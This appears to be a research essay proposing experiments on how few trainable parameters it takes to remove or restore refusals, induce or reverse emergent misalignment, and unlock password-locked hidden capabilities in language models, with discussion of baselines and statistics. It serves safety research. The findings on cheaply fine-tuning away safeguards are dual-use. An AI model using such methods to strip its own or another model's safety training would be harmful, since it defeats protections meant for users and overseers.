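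To test for resistance to new training, the researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers (backward) and earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers (forward). Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The average gap was 0.014 on safety data, 0.025 on questions about common misconceptions and 0.039 on general instructions. So the asymmetry wasn't specific to safety and was, if anything, smallest there. One weakness of this test is that the earlier checkpoints' answers may just have been more predictable.

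They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. On both tasks, models given more examples in the first stage scored higher at the start of the second, but their scores fell faster. This effect, called rebound, grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining.

Huang and colleagues also found that models they had trained into emergent misalignment returned to normal within a few steps of harmless training, so models don't simply drift away from safety. Models that had learned safety from answers in a single fixed template lost it faster than models that had learned from varied answers, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. Refusals tend to be short and uniform, which could make them fragile for reasons unrelated to harm.

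Drift back toward pretrained behavior would explain why refusals break so easily, but not how Fu and colleagues disabled translation with a rank-2 adapter, since that change moves the model away from its pretrained behavior.

Ordinary fine-tuning data can also produce what looks like drift. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five chat models to refuse less and, separately, to give shorter answers. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the refusal edit kept 31% of its effect on average and the brevity edit kept 73%, though the researchers warn that the two percentages aren't directly comparable. They attribute the difference to the data, which contained about 0.1% refusals but nothing comparable that encouraged long answers. The refusals came back even though the training had undone less than 1% of the edit to the weights, so a behavior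 can return through other changes to the weights. In this case, the behavior moved back toward safety training rather than pretraining.

### A neutral restraint as the removal arm

A fair comparison for removing refusals would be removing a harmless restraint that researchers had trained into a model. For example, they could train a model that converts units correctly to decline all unit conversions, then train it to answer them again. The model would keep the ability while restrained, as the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues did, so removing the restraint wouldn't require teaching it anything. Researchers can also check the answers exactly. They should count the removal as complete only when the model converts units as accurately as it did at the start, so that breaking its output doesn't count as removing the restraint.

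The safety arm can also use a planted rule, such as declining to repeat the phone numbers of fictional private people. Researchers would train this rule and the conversion rule into copies of the same small research model, with the same number of examples, variety of wording and length of training. Nobody would have to remove a real safeguard, and the two rules would be equally recent. If the privacy rule took fewer trainable coordinates to remove than the conversion rule, a rule's content would affect how easily it can be removed. If both rules took fewer coordinates to remove than to install, the number needed would depend on whether training removes a rule or adds one.

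Removal can be scored as in He et al., who measured how much of the planted behavior remained, whether it returned after further training, and how well the model kept its other abilities. Their results also show why the target should be the original rate rather than zero. Before they planted a habit of following misleading hints, GPT-OSS-20B already followed them on 26.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Planting raised this to 70.3%, and supervised removal lowered it to 5.9%, well below the original rate. Going that low may take a larger update than returning to the original rate would.

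To measure drift, researchers could train another copy of each restrained model for the same number of steps on text that involves neither rule. If the conversion restraint loses 30% of its strength this way and 90% when the training targets it, the targeted data accounts for only about 60 percentage points of the loss.

Each measurement needs a fresh copy of the model, because models retain traces of earlier training that don't appear in their scores. Huang and colleagues trained a behavior into models, reversed it until the score was back near its starting level, and trained it in again. The behavior returned faster when the first round of training had lasted longer, and this held for safety, emergent misalignment and film-review sentiment. Reusing a model that has already gained and lost a restraint would therefore underestimate how much training it takes to install one.

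## Controls for starting rates and surface cues

Two training runs with equal budgets are hard to compare if the behaviors they train start at different rates. A behavior that a model already shows in three out of four answers has less room to increase than one it almost never shows. Training data can also shift a trait through a superficial feature such as answer length, and a safety test can score broken text as harmful. Each of these problems can make a safety trait look easier or harder to change than it is.

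### Share of the final score and gap recovered

The usual threshold for intrinsic dimension, d90, is 90% of the fully fine-tuned score, regardless of the model's starting score. The table applies this threshold to two changes from earlier experiments: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rise from 76% to 95% on math word problems, and the rise in Llama-3.1's attack success rate after Zhang and colleagues trained it on 100 harmful examples.

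| | Math word problems | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76% | 1.5% |
| After training | 95% | 95.5% |
| 90% of the final score | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| Share of the gain needed to get there | 50% | 90% |
| Full change in log-odds | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Change in log-odds needed to get there | 0.6 | 6.0 |

The two thresholds are almost the same, but the math model reaches its threshold after half of its improvement, whereas the other model has to make nearly the whole change. For a starting score S and a final score F,

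share of the gain required = (0.9F − S) / (F − S)

If S is higher than 0.9F, the model passes the threshold before any training, so d90 is zero. This happens in Morris and colleagues' experiment with harder problems, where GSM8K accuracy starts at 88.2% and full fine-tuning brings it to 91.7%, which puts the threshold at 82.5%.

The rule also fails when training lowers the score. Repairing refusals brings the attack success rate down toward zero, so 90% of the final rate is also close to zero. Researchers could count refusals instead, but the result shouldn't depend on whether they count refusals or successful attacks. Measuring the share of the gap recovered avoids both problems. Recovering 90% of the gap means reaching 93.1% on the math problems and 86.1% on the harmful requests, and the same adapter meets that threshold whether researchers count successes or failures.

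### When to use log-odds

Gap recovered still counts a rise from 1% to 11% the same as a rise from 45% to 55%. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, the first rise is much larger. The change in harmful compliance is four times the change in math when both are measured in log-odds. An increase of 1.8 in log-odds, which would raise the math score from 76% to 95%, would raise harmful compliance from 1.5% to only 8.4%.

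Log-odds are a fairer scale than percentages when every prompt starts with about the same probability and training pushes them all equally, as in Li and Liu's formula for selecting between refusing and complying. Percentages are fairer when each prompt is either a success or a failure and we want to know how many have switched.

Averaging success rates before converting them to log-odds can mislead. Suppose a model solves 76% of math problems 99% of the time and the rest 3% of the time, so its average success rate is 76%. To raise that average to 95%, it has to solve the hard problems about 82% of the time. This requires an increase of 5.0 in log-odds on each hard problem, whereas the change in the average suggests only 1.8. Researchers should therefore sample many answers to each prompt and compute the log-odds for each prompt before averaging.

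Rates near zero also make changes in log-odds hard to estimate. On 330 test requests, 1.5% is five answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.5%. The full change in log-odds could be anywhere from about 6.4 to 8.1, even if we ignore the uncertainty in the final rate. The repaired Llama model answered none of the harmful requests, which gives log-odds of minus infinity. Researchers could sensibly report gap recovered as the main result and log-odds as a check, using only prompts whose rates they can estimate.

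### The majority-class rate on MRPC

The paraphrase task MRPC, for which Aghajanyan and colleagues found the well-known dimension of about 200, has a high starting point that is easy to overlook. According to Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, 68% of its sentence pairs are paraphrases. A model that always answers "paraphrase" is therefore right 68% of the time without reading anything. (*Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives 67.4% for the training set and 68.4% for the development set.)

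RoBERTa-Large typically reaches about 90% accuracy on MRPC after full fine-tuning, which puts the d90 threshold at about 81%. Reaching that threshold from the majority-class rate of 68% takes 59% of the available gain, or about half of it in log-odds. The majority-class rate is a better starting point than the untrained model's score because Aghajanyan and colleagues added a randomly initialized output layer, whose initial predictions are uninformative. Elsewhere, they omitted pretraining checkpoints that didn't beat the majority-class rate after full fine-tuning.

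The question-matching task QQP has a lower majority-class rate, 63%. With a final accuracy of about 92%, its d90 threshold requires 68% of the gain over that rate. So part of the difference between RoBERTa-Large's 207 dimensions for MRPC and 774 for QQP may come from the stricter requirement.

Wang and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of paraphrases a model finds with how often it is right when it claims one. Using F1 here would make the problem worse. Always answering "paraphrase" gives an F1 of 81%, so if full fine-tuning reached 90%, the constant answer would come within a fraction of a point of the d90 threshold.

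Correcting for starting rates strengthens the case that safety traits are unusually low-dimensional. Recovering 90% of the gain on MRPC would mean reaching about 88% accuracy rather than 81%, which would probably take more than 200 coordinates. The correction would barely change the number of coordinates needed for harmful compliance, since its d90 threshold already requires 90% of the gain.

### Three baselines for the 13-parameter result

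A wrong starting score distorts every measure of improvement. Morris and colleagues give two GSM8K baselines for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 76% and 88.2%, and credit the higher one to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). But Zeng and colleagues trained only base models, which have had no instruction training. Their scores for the base Qwen2.5-7B match those Morris and colleagues list for the Instruct version on all six benchmarks, before training and after full fine-tuning.

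The developers' own GSM8K figure for the Instruct model, in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), is 91.6%. The apparent benefit of training 13 parameters depends on which baseline one uses:

| Baseline | Score with 13 parameters | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% (Morris and colleagues, GSM8K training) | 91% | 15 | 1.2 |
| 88.2% (Zeng and colleagues, base model) | 91.8% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
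| 91.6% (the developers, Instruct model) | 91.8% | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The last row compares scores from different prompts and settings, so it doesn't prove that the training achieved nothing. Sampling settings may also explain part of the spread, as they did for the base model in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments. But a comparison between safety and math can't rely on the 15-point gain when a better prompt might have produced most of it.

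The mismatch also affects the result in which 13 parameters appeared to recover 66% of the gap across the six benchmarks. Either Morris and colleagues trained the base model and mislabeled it, or they compared a trained Instruct model with an untrained base model. In the second case, some of the gain would come from the developers' instruction training. The score on MATH-500 rose from 64.6% to 74.6% with 13 parameters. The developers report 75.5% for the unmodified Instruct model on MATH, the larger set from which those 500 problems come.

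In a LessWrong post, *incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent llm*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a similar problem in several reinforcement learning papers, whose starting scores were far below official or standardized ones. In some cases, the trained model did worse than the correctly tested original. They suggest that the right answer format, better answer extraction, recommended sampling temperatures and a few examples in the prompt could produce the reported gains without changing any weights.

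### Predicting the shift before training

An average starting rate can hide large differences between prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations before harmful training predict which prompts will later get harmful answers. They recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on each test prompt, measured them along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear model to predict how harmless the answers would be after training on risky financial advice or insecure code.

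The predictions explained 22–52% of the variation between prompts, and activations from the pretrained model worked nearly as well as those from the chat model. So some of the outcome is predictable before training begins. This fits the prior-knowledge view, but the activations also encode a prompt's topic, which could account for some of the predictions' accuracy. For example, a model trained on bad financial advice may simply give worse answers to questions about money. Comparing these predictions with ones made from topic labels alone would show how much the activations add.

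The harmlessness of the pretrained model's actual answers was a weaker predictor. Its average correlation with harmlessness after the harmful training was about 0.3, or roughly 9% of the variation. Some questions ended up above their pretrained scores and others below. On a 100-point scale of harmlessness, one complaint about a husband scored 67.9 in the pretrained coding model, 99.1 in the chat version and 93.7 after training on insecure code. A question about making a quick buck scored 95.7, 100.0 and 73.7. This last score is well below the pretrained one, so the harmful training didn't just return the model to its earlier behavior on that question.

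In the same experiments, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also trained models on human-written chemistry answers from Stack Exchange. The lowest-voted answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-voted answers did too, to a lesser extent. Good advice should not make a model malicious, so at least part of the shift must have come from something other than bad content, perhaps the narrow subject or the style.

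### Answer length and rapid realignment

Rao and colleagues encountered a surface cue of this kind while studying whether a misaligned model can recover. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, in three phases ordered either risky–safe–risky or safe–risky–safe. They used both the rank-1 adapter described earlier and a rank-32 adapter. At regular checkpoints they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini rate them. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

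Misalignment rose sharply during the first risky phase and fell within 40 examples of safe advice. With the rank-1 adapter, it then stayed low even when training on the risky data resumed. Taken at face value, this would mean that alignment can be restored with few examples and is then hard to remove a second time.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they rewrote the safe answers to similar lengths and repeated the experiment. Their descriptions of the outcome conflict. In the abstract, they write that the rapid realignment largely disappeared. In the results, they still describe rapid realignment after the lengths were equalized, but report that risky data could now misalign a realigned model again.

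Only the first account would undermine the figure of 40 examples. The experiments support the second more directly, since the researchers describe seeing the repeated cycles. Either way, the apparent resistance to renewed misalignment came from the data rather than the trait. This may be because longer safe answers contain more scored tokens, so the model received more training in the safe phase than in the risky phases before and after it.

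The test was also small, with only eight questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which the one that fitted the harmful data better was also better aligned. Such differences reached 16–17 points with 24 questions, even with 100 answers to each, but shrank to about 2–4 points with 200 or more questions. Sampling more answers per question can't make up for having so few questions.

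### Incoherent answers and safety judges

Automated judges can also report a safety failure when the model has only lost the ability to write normally. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, judged unsafe. Each fine-tuned model shown is the one that was most accurate on its task.

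| Model | Before | After math | After science questions (worked answers) | After science questions (one letter) | After yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Qwen models that learned to answer science questions with a single letter often began answering everything that way, which made them appear to have become far more dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model replied to harmful requests with single characters, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe even though a single character can't help anyone commit a crime.

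A small adapter can break a model's output in many ways, which can distort measurements of dimension. If the judge counts broken output as harmful, the smallest adapter that appears to remove safety may be one that makes the output incoherent. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that answers "no" to every request would look very safe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which they computed by having GPT-2 predict the answers. A separate coherence rating, like the one Rao and colleagues used, catches some of the same failures. But discarding incoherent answers changes the denominator of the harmful rate. If 40 of 100 answers are incoherent and 6 of the others are harmful, the rate is 6% of all answers or 10% of coherent ones. Researchers should report both rates and the number of answers they discarded, and have people read a sample of the answers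 from each adapter size.

### Sham training

A safety experiment also needs sham training, meaning training on neutral data that matches the safety data in everything except content. In the table of harmless tasks, fine-tuning unrelated to safety moved Qwen3-4B's unsafe rate from 27% to as low as 5% and as high as 49%. If a safety intervention moved the rate by ten points, the change might come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the safety content.

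A sham run shows how far the safety score moves when training doesn't target safety. It differs from a control task, which shows how many coordinates another behavior needs. For the one-example repair, the sham example could pair a harmless question with a harmless two-sentence answer of the same length as the refusal. Researchers would train the model on it for the same ten passes, with the same adapter and learning rate. They should use several sham examples, since one might affect refusals by accident.

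Suppose, hypothetically, that training on the refusal lowers a damaged model's attack success rate from 95% to 5%, and training on the sham examples lowers it to 60% on average. Then 35 points of the refusal's 90-point drop come from training on any short, polite answer. Such a result is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues brought the rate to zero with an example in which the model failed to understand the question. The sham examples have to be tested at every adapter size, since a larger adapter can disturb the model more. The relevant count is the smallest adapter size at which the refusal lowers the attack success rate more than the sham examples do, by a margin chosen in advance.

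For emergent misalignment, the good-answer controls described earlier can serve as shams if their answers match the bad ones in length and style. The chemistry results suggest that even good answers may cause some misalignment, so researchers would subtract that amount from the misalignment caused by the bad answers. They should also compare the runs at similar training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that models that fit the narrow data more closely were usually more misaligned, so a sham that the model barely learns would make the harmful content look more important than it is.

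In reinforcement learning, the sham training can use random rewards. Some researchers have reported that even random rewards raise Qwen's math scores, although Chandak and colleagues question the baselines behind such results. Starting the sham and real training from the same carefully measured baseline would show whether the gain is genuine.

### Starting rates, over-refusal and new prompts

To measure the starting rate, researchers should sample each prompt many times before training, using the best prompt format they can find and the same sampling settings they will use after training. Fifty samples with no refusals are still consistent with a refusal rate as high as about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples, so it makes sense to draw that many per prompt for a small subset of prompts and 50 per prompt for the rest.

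Attack success rate needs a companion measure, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect score. One option comes from the same problem as MRPC's majority class. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) compares accuracy with informedness, a score that stays near zero for guessing even when one answer is much more common. Applied to refusals, it is

informedness = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

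Informedness is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. The refusal-only training that López-Ávila and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B achieved little by this measure, raising informedness from about 7 points to 11. The XSTest benchmark suits this check because it has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether a drop in unsafe answers came with more refusals of harmless prompts.

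The final test should include types of prompts that were not used in training or in choosing the adapter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that math-trained Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Rao and colleagues saw little sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, although the same kind of training produced harmful answers to innocent questions. A claim about a broad trait therefore needs tests on both harmful requests and innocent questions.

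A test prompt can be worded differently from the training prompts and still produce similar activations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also changed in more similar directions. In the middle of the network, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. Researchers could measure the overlap before training and report results separately for prompts with high and low overlap. If a small adapter restores refusals only on the high-overlap prompts, its effect is narrower than the trait it was meant to restore.

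## One experiment that separates the three explanations

When Zhang and colleagues repaired refusals with one example, the training concerned safety and added a behavior that the model had shown before. Any of these three features could explain why so little training was enough. An experiment can separate them by varying three factors: content (safety or neutral), direction (adding or removing a behavior) and prior availability (whether the model already has the behavior that training should produce). Combining the two levels of each factor gives eight conditions.

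No published study seems to have crossed all three factors while also varying the number of trainable coordinates. Ponkshe and colleagues probably came closest. They compared safety, harmful and math updates and included random controls, but they didn't vary the number of trainable coordinates or the model's prior knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* varied the number of trained parameters, and the multiplication experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe varied prior knowledge. The remaining step is to combine these methods with a comparison between safety and neutral tasks.

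### Filling the eight cells

Natural behaviors can't fill every cell of the experiment. Pretraining text is full of refusals, so no pretrained model lacks them entirely. Removing real safeguards from a model also carries risks. Researchers can avoid both problems by training models on invented rules instead.

Suppose a model answers questions for a fictional chemical supplier with 80 made-up products. Half of the products, chosen at random, are on a list, and the model should decline to quote prices for them. In the safety version, the products on the list are hazardous. In the neutral version, they are discontinued. Each version has four cells:

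| Direction | Behavior available | Behavior not available |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition: start declining the listed products | The model has learned the list but uses it only after a password | The model has never seen the list |
| Removal: stop declining them and quote their prices | The model has learned the prices but gives them only after a password | The model has never seen the prices |

The password method comes from Greenblatt and colleagues, who placed an odd sentence at the beginning and end of each prompt that should unlock the hidden ability. Of the prompts that should not unlock it, 20% had no password and 80% had a wrong one, which teaches a model to respond to the exact password rather than to any strange sentence. *The Elicitation Game* also tests elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden capabilities. In this experiment, researchers use the password to confirm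 that a behavior is available before the main training begins. Models in the "not available" cells should receive the same amount of password training on another supplier's products.

The planted rules also need to be equally strong. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports synthetic experiments in which the effects of misaligned training in one domain spread further to others when the model had learned the task well. If a model followed the hazard rule 98% of the time and the discontinued rule 80% of the time, the difference in strength could look like an effect of safety.

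The hardest cell to interpret is removal when the model doesn't know the prices, because training then has to both remove a rule and teach 40 facts. Researchers could estimate how much the facts contribute by teaching the same prices to a model that never had the rule.

The hazardous and discontinued lists form one task pair. The experiment needs about 20 such pairs on different subjects, each matched for difficulty.

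### Running the training

The researchers could use supervised training throughout, on the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. For each task, the model first writes the target answers itself, with the rule and any facts it needs in the prompt. It is then trained to give the same answers without the rule or facts, with the loss computed only on the answer tokens. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes this procedure for 75 behaviors per model, using the same 160 instructions and 300 training steps for each. The same procedure can therefore cover many tasks with equal numbers of examples and steps.

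For each random seed, the researchers draw 100,000 random directions in the space of all the weights. They train along the first 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and all 100,000 directions, keeping the other coordinates at zero, so each larger subspace contains the smaller ones. Both tasks in a pair use the same directions, which prevents a lucky draw from favoring one of them.

At each size, the researchers try seven learning rates on two spare task pairs and use the best rate for all other pairs. They also train every task with all weights free to measure the full gap, and they include sham runs at every size.

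Learning rate also affects how broadly a trait appears. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trained persona inside and outside the training domain. Changing the learning rate or training time mostly moved models along a single line relating the two frequencies, and Qwen and Llama models shared that line. A narrower trait may just be a more weakly trained one, so researchers should compare breadth between models that show the trait equally often in the training domain. Changing which layers were trained could alter the line's slope, which is a reason to spread the random directions over the same layers in every run.

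The test uses reworded questions about the same products. In the removal cells, an answer passes only if it gives the right price, so incoherent replies like those that a safety classifier mislabeled in experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues would fail.

### Fitting a curve and finding d50

For each task and seed, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the share of the gap recovered, g, at each dimension d:

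g(d) = 1 / (1 + (d50/d)ᵇ)

This curve is logistic in the logarithm of d, the shape that *Quantifying Elicitation* found for ordinary tasks. The parameter d50 is the number of coordinates that recovers half the gap, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. With d50 = 60 and b = 0.65, the runs at the six values of d recover 7%, 24%, 58%, 86%, 97% and 99% of the gap. The fit can estimate a d50 between 10 and 100 even though no run used 60 coordinates.

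The halfway point is easier to estimate than the 90% point because the curve is steepest there. On this curve, an error of 5 percentage points in the gap recovered shifts d50 by a factor of about 1.4 and the 90% point by about 2.4. Researchers should still report b, because two tasks with the same d50 can need very different numbers of coordinates to recover 90%. If 100,000 coordinates recover less than half the gap, they should report d50 as "above 100,000" instead of extending the curve.

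Averaging the seeds before fitting can produce a misleading curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs of the same size can split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. They varied model size, but the same could happen with the number of coordinates. If half the runs recovered the whole gap and half recovered none of it, the average would be 50% even though no single run recovered half.

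### Why more seeds can't replace more task pairs

The main result is the ratio of the neutral d50 to the safety d50. Taking its logarithm makes a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 1/2 equally far from no difference. The researchers then fit

log₁₀ d50 = baseline + content + direction + availability + interactions + task pair + noise

The task-pair term is a random effect, which treats the 20 pairs as a sample of the many that someone could have written. The analysis must also let the effect of content differ between pairs. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses this kind of model to separate the effect of a language from the difficulty of individual math problems.

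Let τ be the spread of the true log ratio between task pairs, σ the spread of log d50 between seeds, p the number of pairs and s the number of seeds per task. The standard error of the average log ratio is then

SE = √((τ² + 2σ²/s) / p)

Suppose τ is 0.3, a factor of two, and σ is 0.2. Running one pair with 100 seeds gives a standard error of 0.30, while 20 pairs with five seeds each take the same number of runs and give 0.07. A researcher with only one pair also can't observe τ, and would estimate a standard error of 0.03 from the spread between seeds alone, a tenth of the true value.

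Knopov and Shvai (2026) make a similar point about benchmarks in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. If one training method happens to suit the chosen benchmark, researchers can't detect this by retraining, no matter how many times they repeat it.

### Showing that a difference is small

The generic view, that fine-tuning changes are generally low-dimensional, predicts little or no difference in dimensionality between safety and neutral tasks. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't confirm this, because a small experiment would usually fail to find one even if it existed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) commits in advance not to treat such a failure as evidence that two models are equivalent.

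In an equivalence test, the researchers assume that the true ratio lies outside a chosen margin until the data show otherwise. They set the margin before the experiment, here a factor of two. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against ratios of 2 or more and one against ratios of 1/2 or less. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely between 1/2 and 2. A factor of two is a reasonable margin because switching the type of random coordinates changed the published dimension of one paraphrase task by factors of 1.6 and 2.4 in two models.

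Suppose the observed ratio is 1.2 and the spreads are as assumed above. With five pairs, the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.5. Neither the difference nor the equivalence test is significant, so the result supports none of the views. With 20 pairs, the interval runs from 0.9 to 1.6, and the equivalence test passes, which supports the generic view. Researchers can also report the tightest margin that the data support, which is a factor of 1.6 with 20 pairs. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports such a margin for a different question.

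Knopov and Shvai show how easily an experiment can be too small for this test. They had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, and the average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet with a margin of 0.01, the design had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were truly identical. Adapting their formula to task pairs gives

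p ≥ (τ² + 2σ²/s) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / (log₁₀ 2)²

for an 80% chance of success when the true ratio is 1. This gives about 10 pairs, or 12 after their correction for small samples. If the true ratio is 1.3, about 20 are necessary.

The safety-specific view should meet the same standard. With enough data, even a ratio of 1.05 becomes statistically significant, but a difference that small wouldn't make safety traits unusually low-dimensional. The whole interval should lie above 2 to support that claim.

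### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "near 1" means the interval lies between 1/2 and 2, and "above 2" means the whole interval is above 2. Each column compares d50 between two levels of one factor, with the other two factors held fixed.

| If this is true | Neutral ÷ safety | Not available ÷ available | Acquisition ÷ removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety traits are unusually low-dimensional | Above 2 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
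| Fine-tuning changes are generally low-dimensional | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Prior knowledge sets the size | Near 1 | Above 2 | Near 1 |
| Safety content and prior knowledge both matter | Above 2 | Above 2 | Near 1 |
| Models store learned safety rules compactly | Above 2 only when available | Above 2, mainly for safety | Near 1 |
| Removal is easy whatever the content | Near 1 | Near 1 | Above 2 |
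| Only safety rules are easy to remove | Above 2 only for removal | Near 1 | Above 2 only for safety |

For the generic view to be right, d50 must also be small in absolute terms. If every cell needed more than 100,000 coordinates, safety would be ordinary, but fine-tuning would be higher-dimensional than the view assumes.

Outcomes in which one factor changes the effect of another are the hardest to establish because they depend on the difference between two ratios. Estimating that difference as precisely as a single ratio can take about twice as many task pairs.

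### A tenfold effect that mostly disappears

Suppose researchers measure ten safety tasks and ten neutral tasks without controlling for prior availability, and nine of the safety tasks restore something the model already knew, compared with one of the neutral tasks.

| Comparison | Safety d50 | Neutral d50 | Neutral ÷ safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, availability uncontrolled | 63 | 635 | 10 |
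| Behavior available | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Behavior not available | 500 | 800 | 1.6 |

The first row gives geometric means, which average the logarithms. Safety appears to need a tenth as many coordinates as neutral tasks, mostly because the two groups have different mixes of tasks. Prior availability changes d50 by a factor of 10 here, and the share of tasks where the behavior was already available differs by 80 percentage points between the groups. That difference alone produces a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, which leaves a factor of 1.6.

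With 20 pairs and the same spreads as before, the interval around 1.6 would run from 1.2 to 2.1. Safety would need fewer coordinates than neutral tasks, but we couldn't tell whether the difference was larger than a factor of two. With 40 pairs, the interval would run from 1.3 to 1.95, so the difference would be real but too small to support the safety-specific view.

### Testing whether safety has its own directions

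The comparisons so far concern only the size of a change. Researchers could test distinctness more directly than the overlap scores of Ponkshe and colleagues do by learning directions from some safety tasks and checking whether those directions make a new safety task easier to learn.

*Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning* (2021) provides a template. It first finds a shared subspace from many tasks, then trains unseen tasks inside it. For the safety test, researchers could fine-tune a model on 15 safety tasks and extract the main directions of change by SVD. The 15 final updates would span at most 15 directions, so it would help to include checkpoints from throughout training, as *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) does. They would do the same for 15 neutral tasks, then measure d50 for new tasks along each set of directions, adding the most important directions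 first. Invented results might look like this:

| Directions | d50, new safety task | d50, new neutral task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 80 |
| Learned from safety tasks | 6 | 16 |
| Learned from neutral tasks | 12 | 8 |

The safety directions reduce d50 by a factor of 10 for the new safety task and 5 for the neutral one. The neutral directions do the reverse. Dividing one comparison by the other gives

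(10/5) ÷ (5/10) = 4

This double ratio would be 1 if both sets of directions helped both kinds of task equally. It cancels out any general usefulness of learned directions, which could be large. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that networks trained on very different tasks share a small set of directions, and that networks can perform new tasks well by learning only a few coefficients along them. Without the neutral columns, this general effect could be mistaken for a safety subspace.

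*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why random directions alone are too weak a baseline. Nadaf extracted activation directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one in four subject areas. The overlap between areas averaged 0.51, which is 657 times the level expected by chance, but directions for writing style overlapped more, at 0.80. Nadaf argues that a formal style looks much the same in any subject, and found that about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. Nadaf also compared weight updates. The first training step on ordinary chat pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code, and both pushed it thousands of times more than a random step.

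A double ratio of 4 wouldn't show that safety is unusually distinct, because any two families of tasks might produce the same ratio. Researchers should repeat the test with two neutral families, such as output formats and translation. If those also gave 4, safety would be no more distinct than they are. The new tasks should also use different refusal wording from the old ones, so that the directions can't help just by making a stock phrase more likely.

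### Cost and the limits of small models

With 20 task pairs, the design has 160 combinations of task, direction and availability. Each combination needs six subspace runs and one full fine-tuning run per seed, so five seeds require 5,600 runs. Testing seven learning rates on the two spare pairs adds 784. For three model sizes, the total is 19,152 runs, excluding planting the behaviors, the sham runs and the transfer test. If a run and its evaluation took an average of ten minutes on one graphics processor, eight would need about 17 days.

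For comparison, *How Low Can You Go* covers 2,098 training runs on ten models. Its reinforcement learning runs each generated about 101,000 answers, so the short supervised runs in this design should need far less compute. A first version with 13 task pairs, three seeds and one model size would take 2,184 runs, not counting the learning-rate search, and would still have about an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if the true ratio were 1.

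*Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026) made a similar sweep affordable by using compact one-layer networks, but using very small language models could change the answer. *How Low Can You Go* trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same math problems with one, two and four coordinates. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.9, 5.4 and 8.4 points on GSM8K, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.2, 0.3 and 2.3. If the safety ratio rose or fell steadily across the three sizes, extrapolating it to a much larger commercial model would be a guess.

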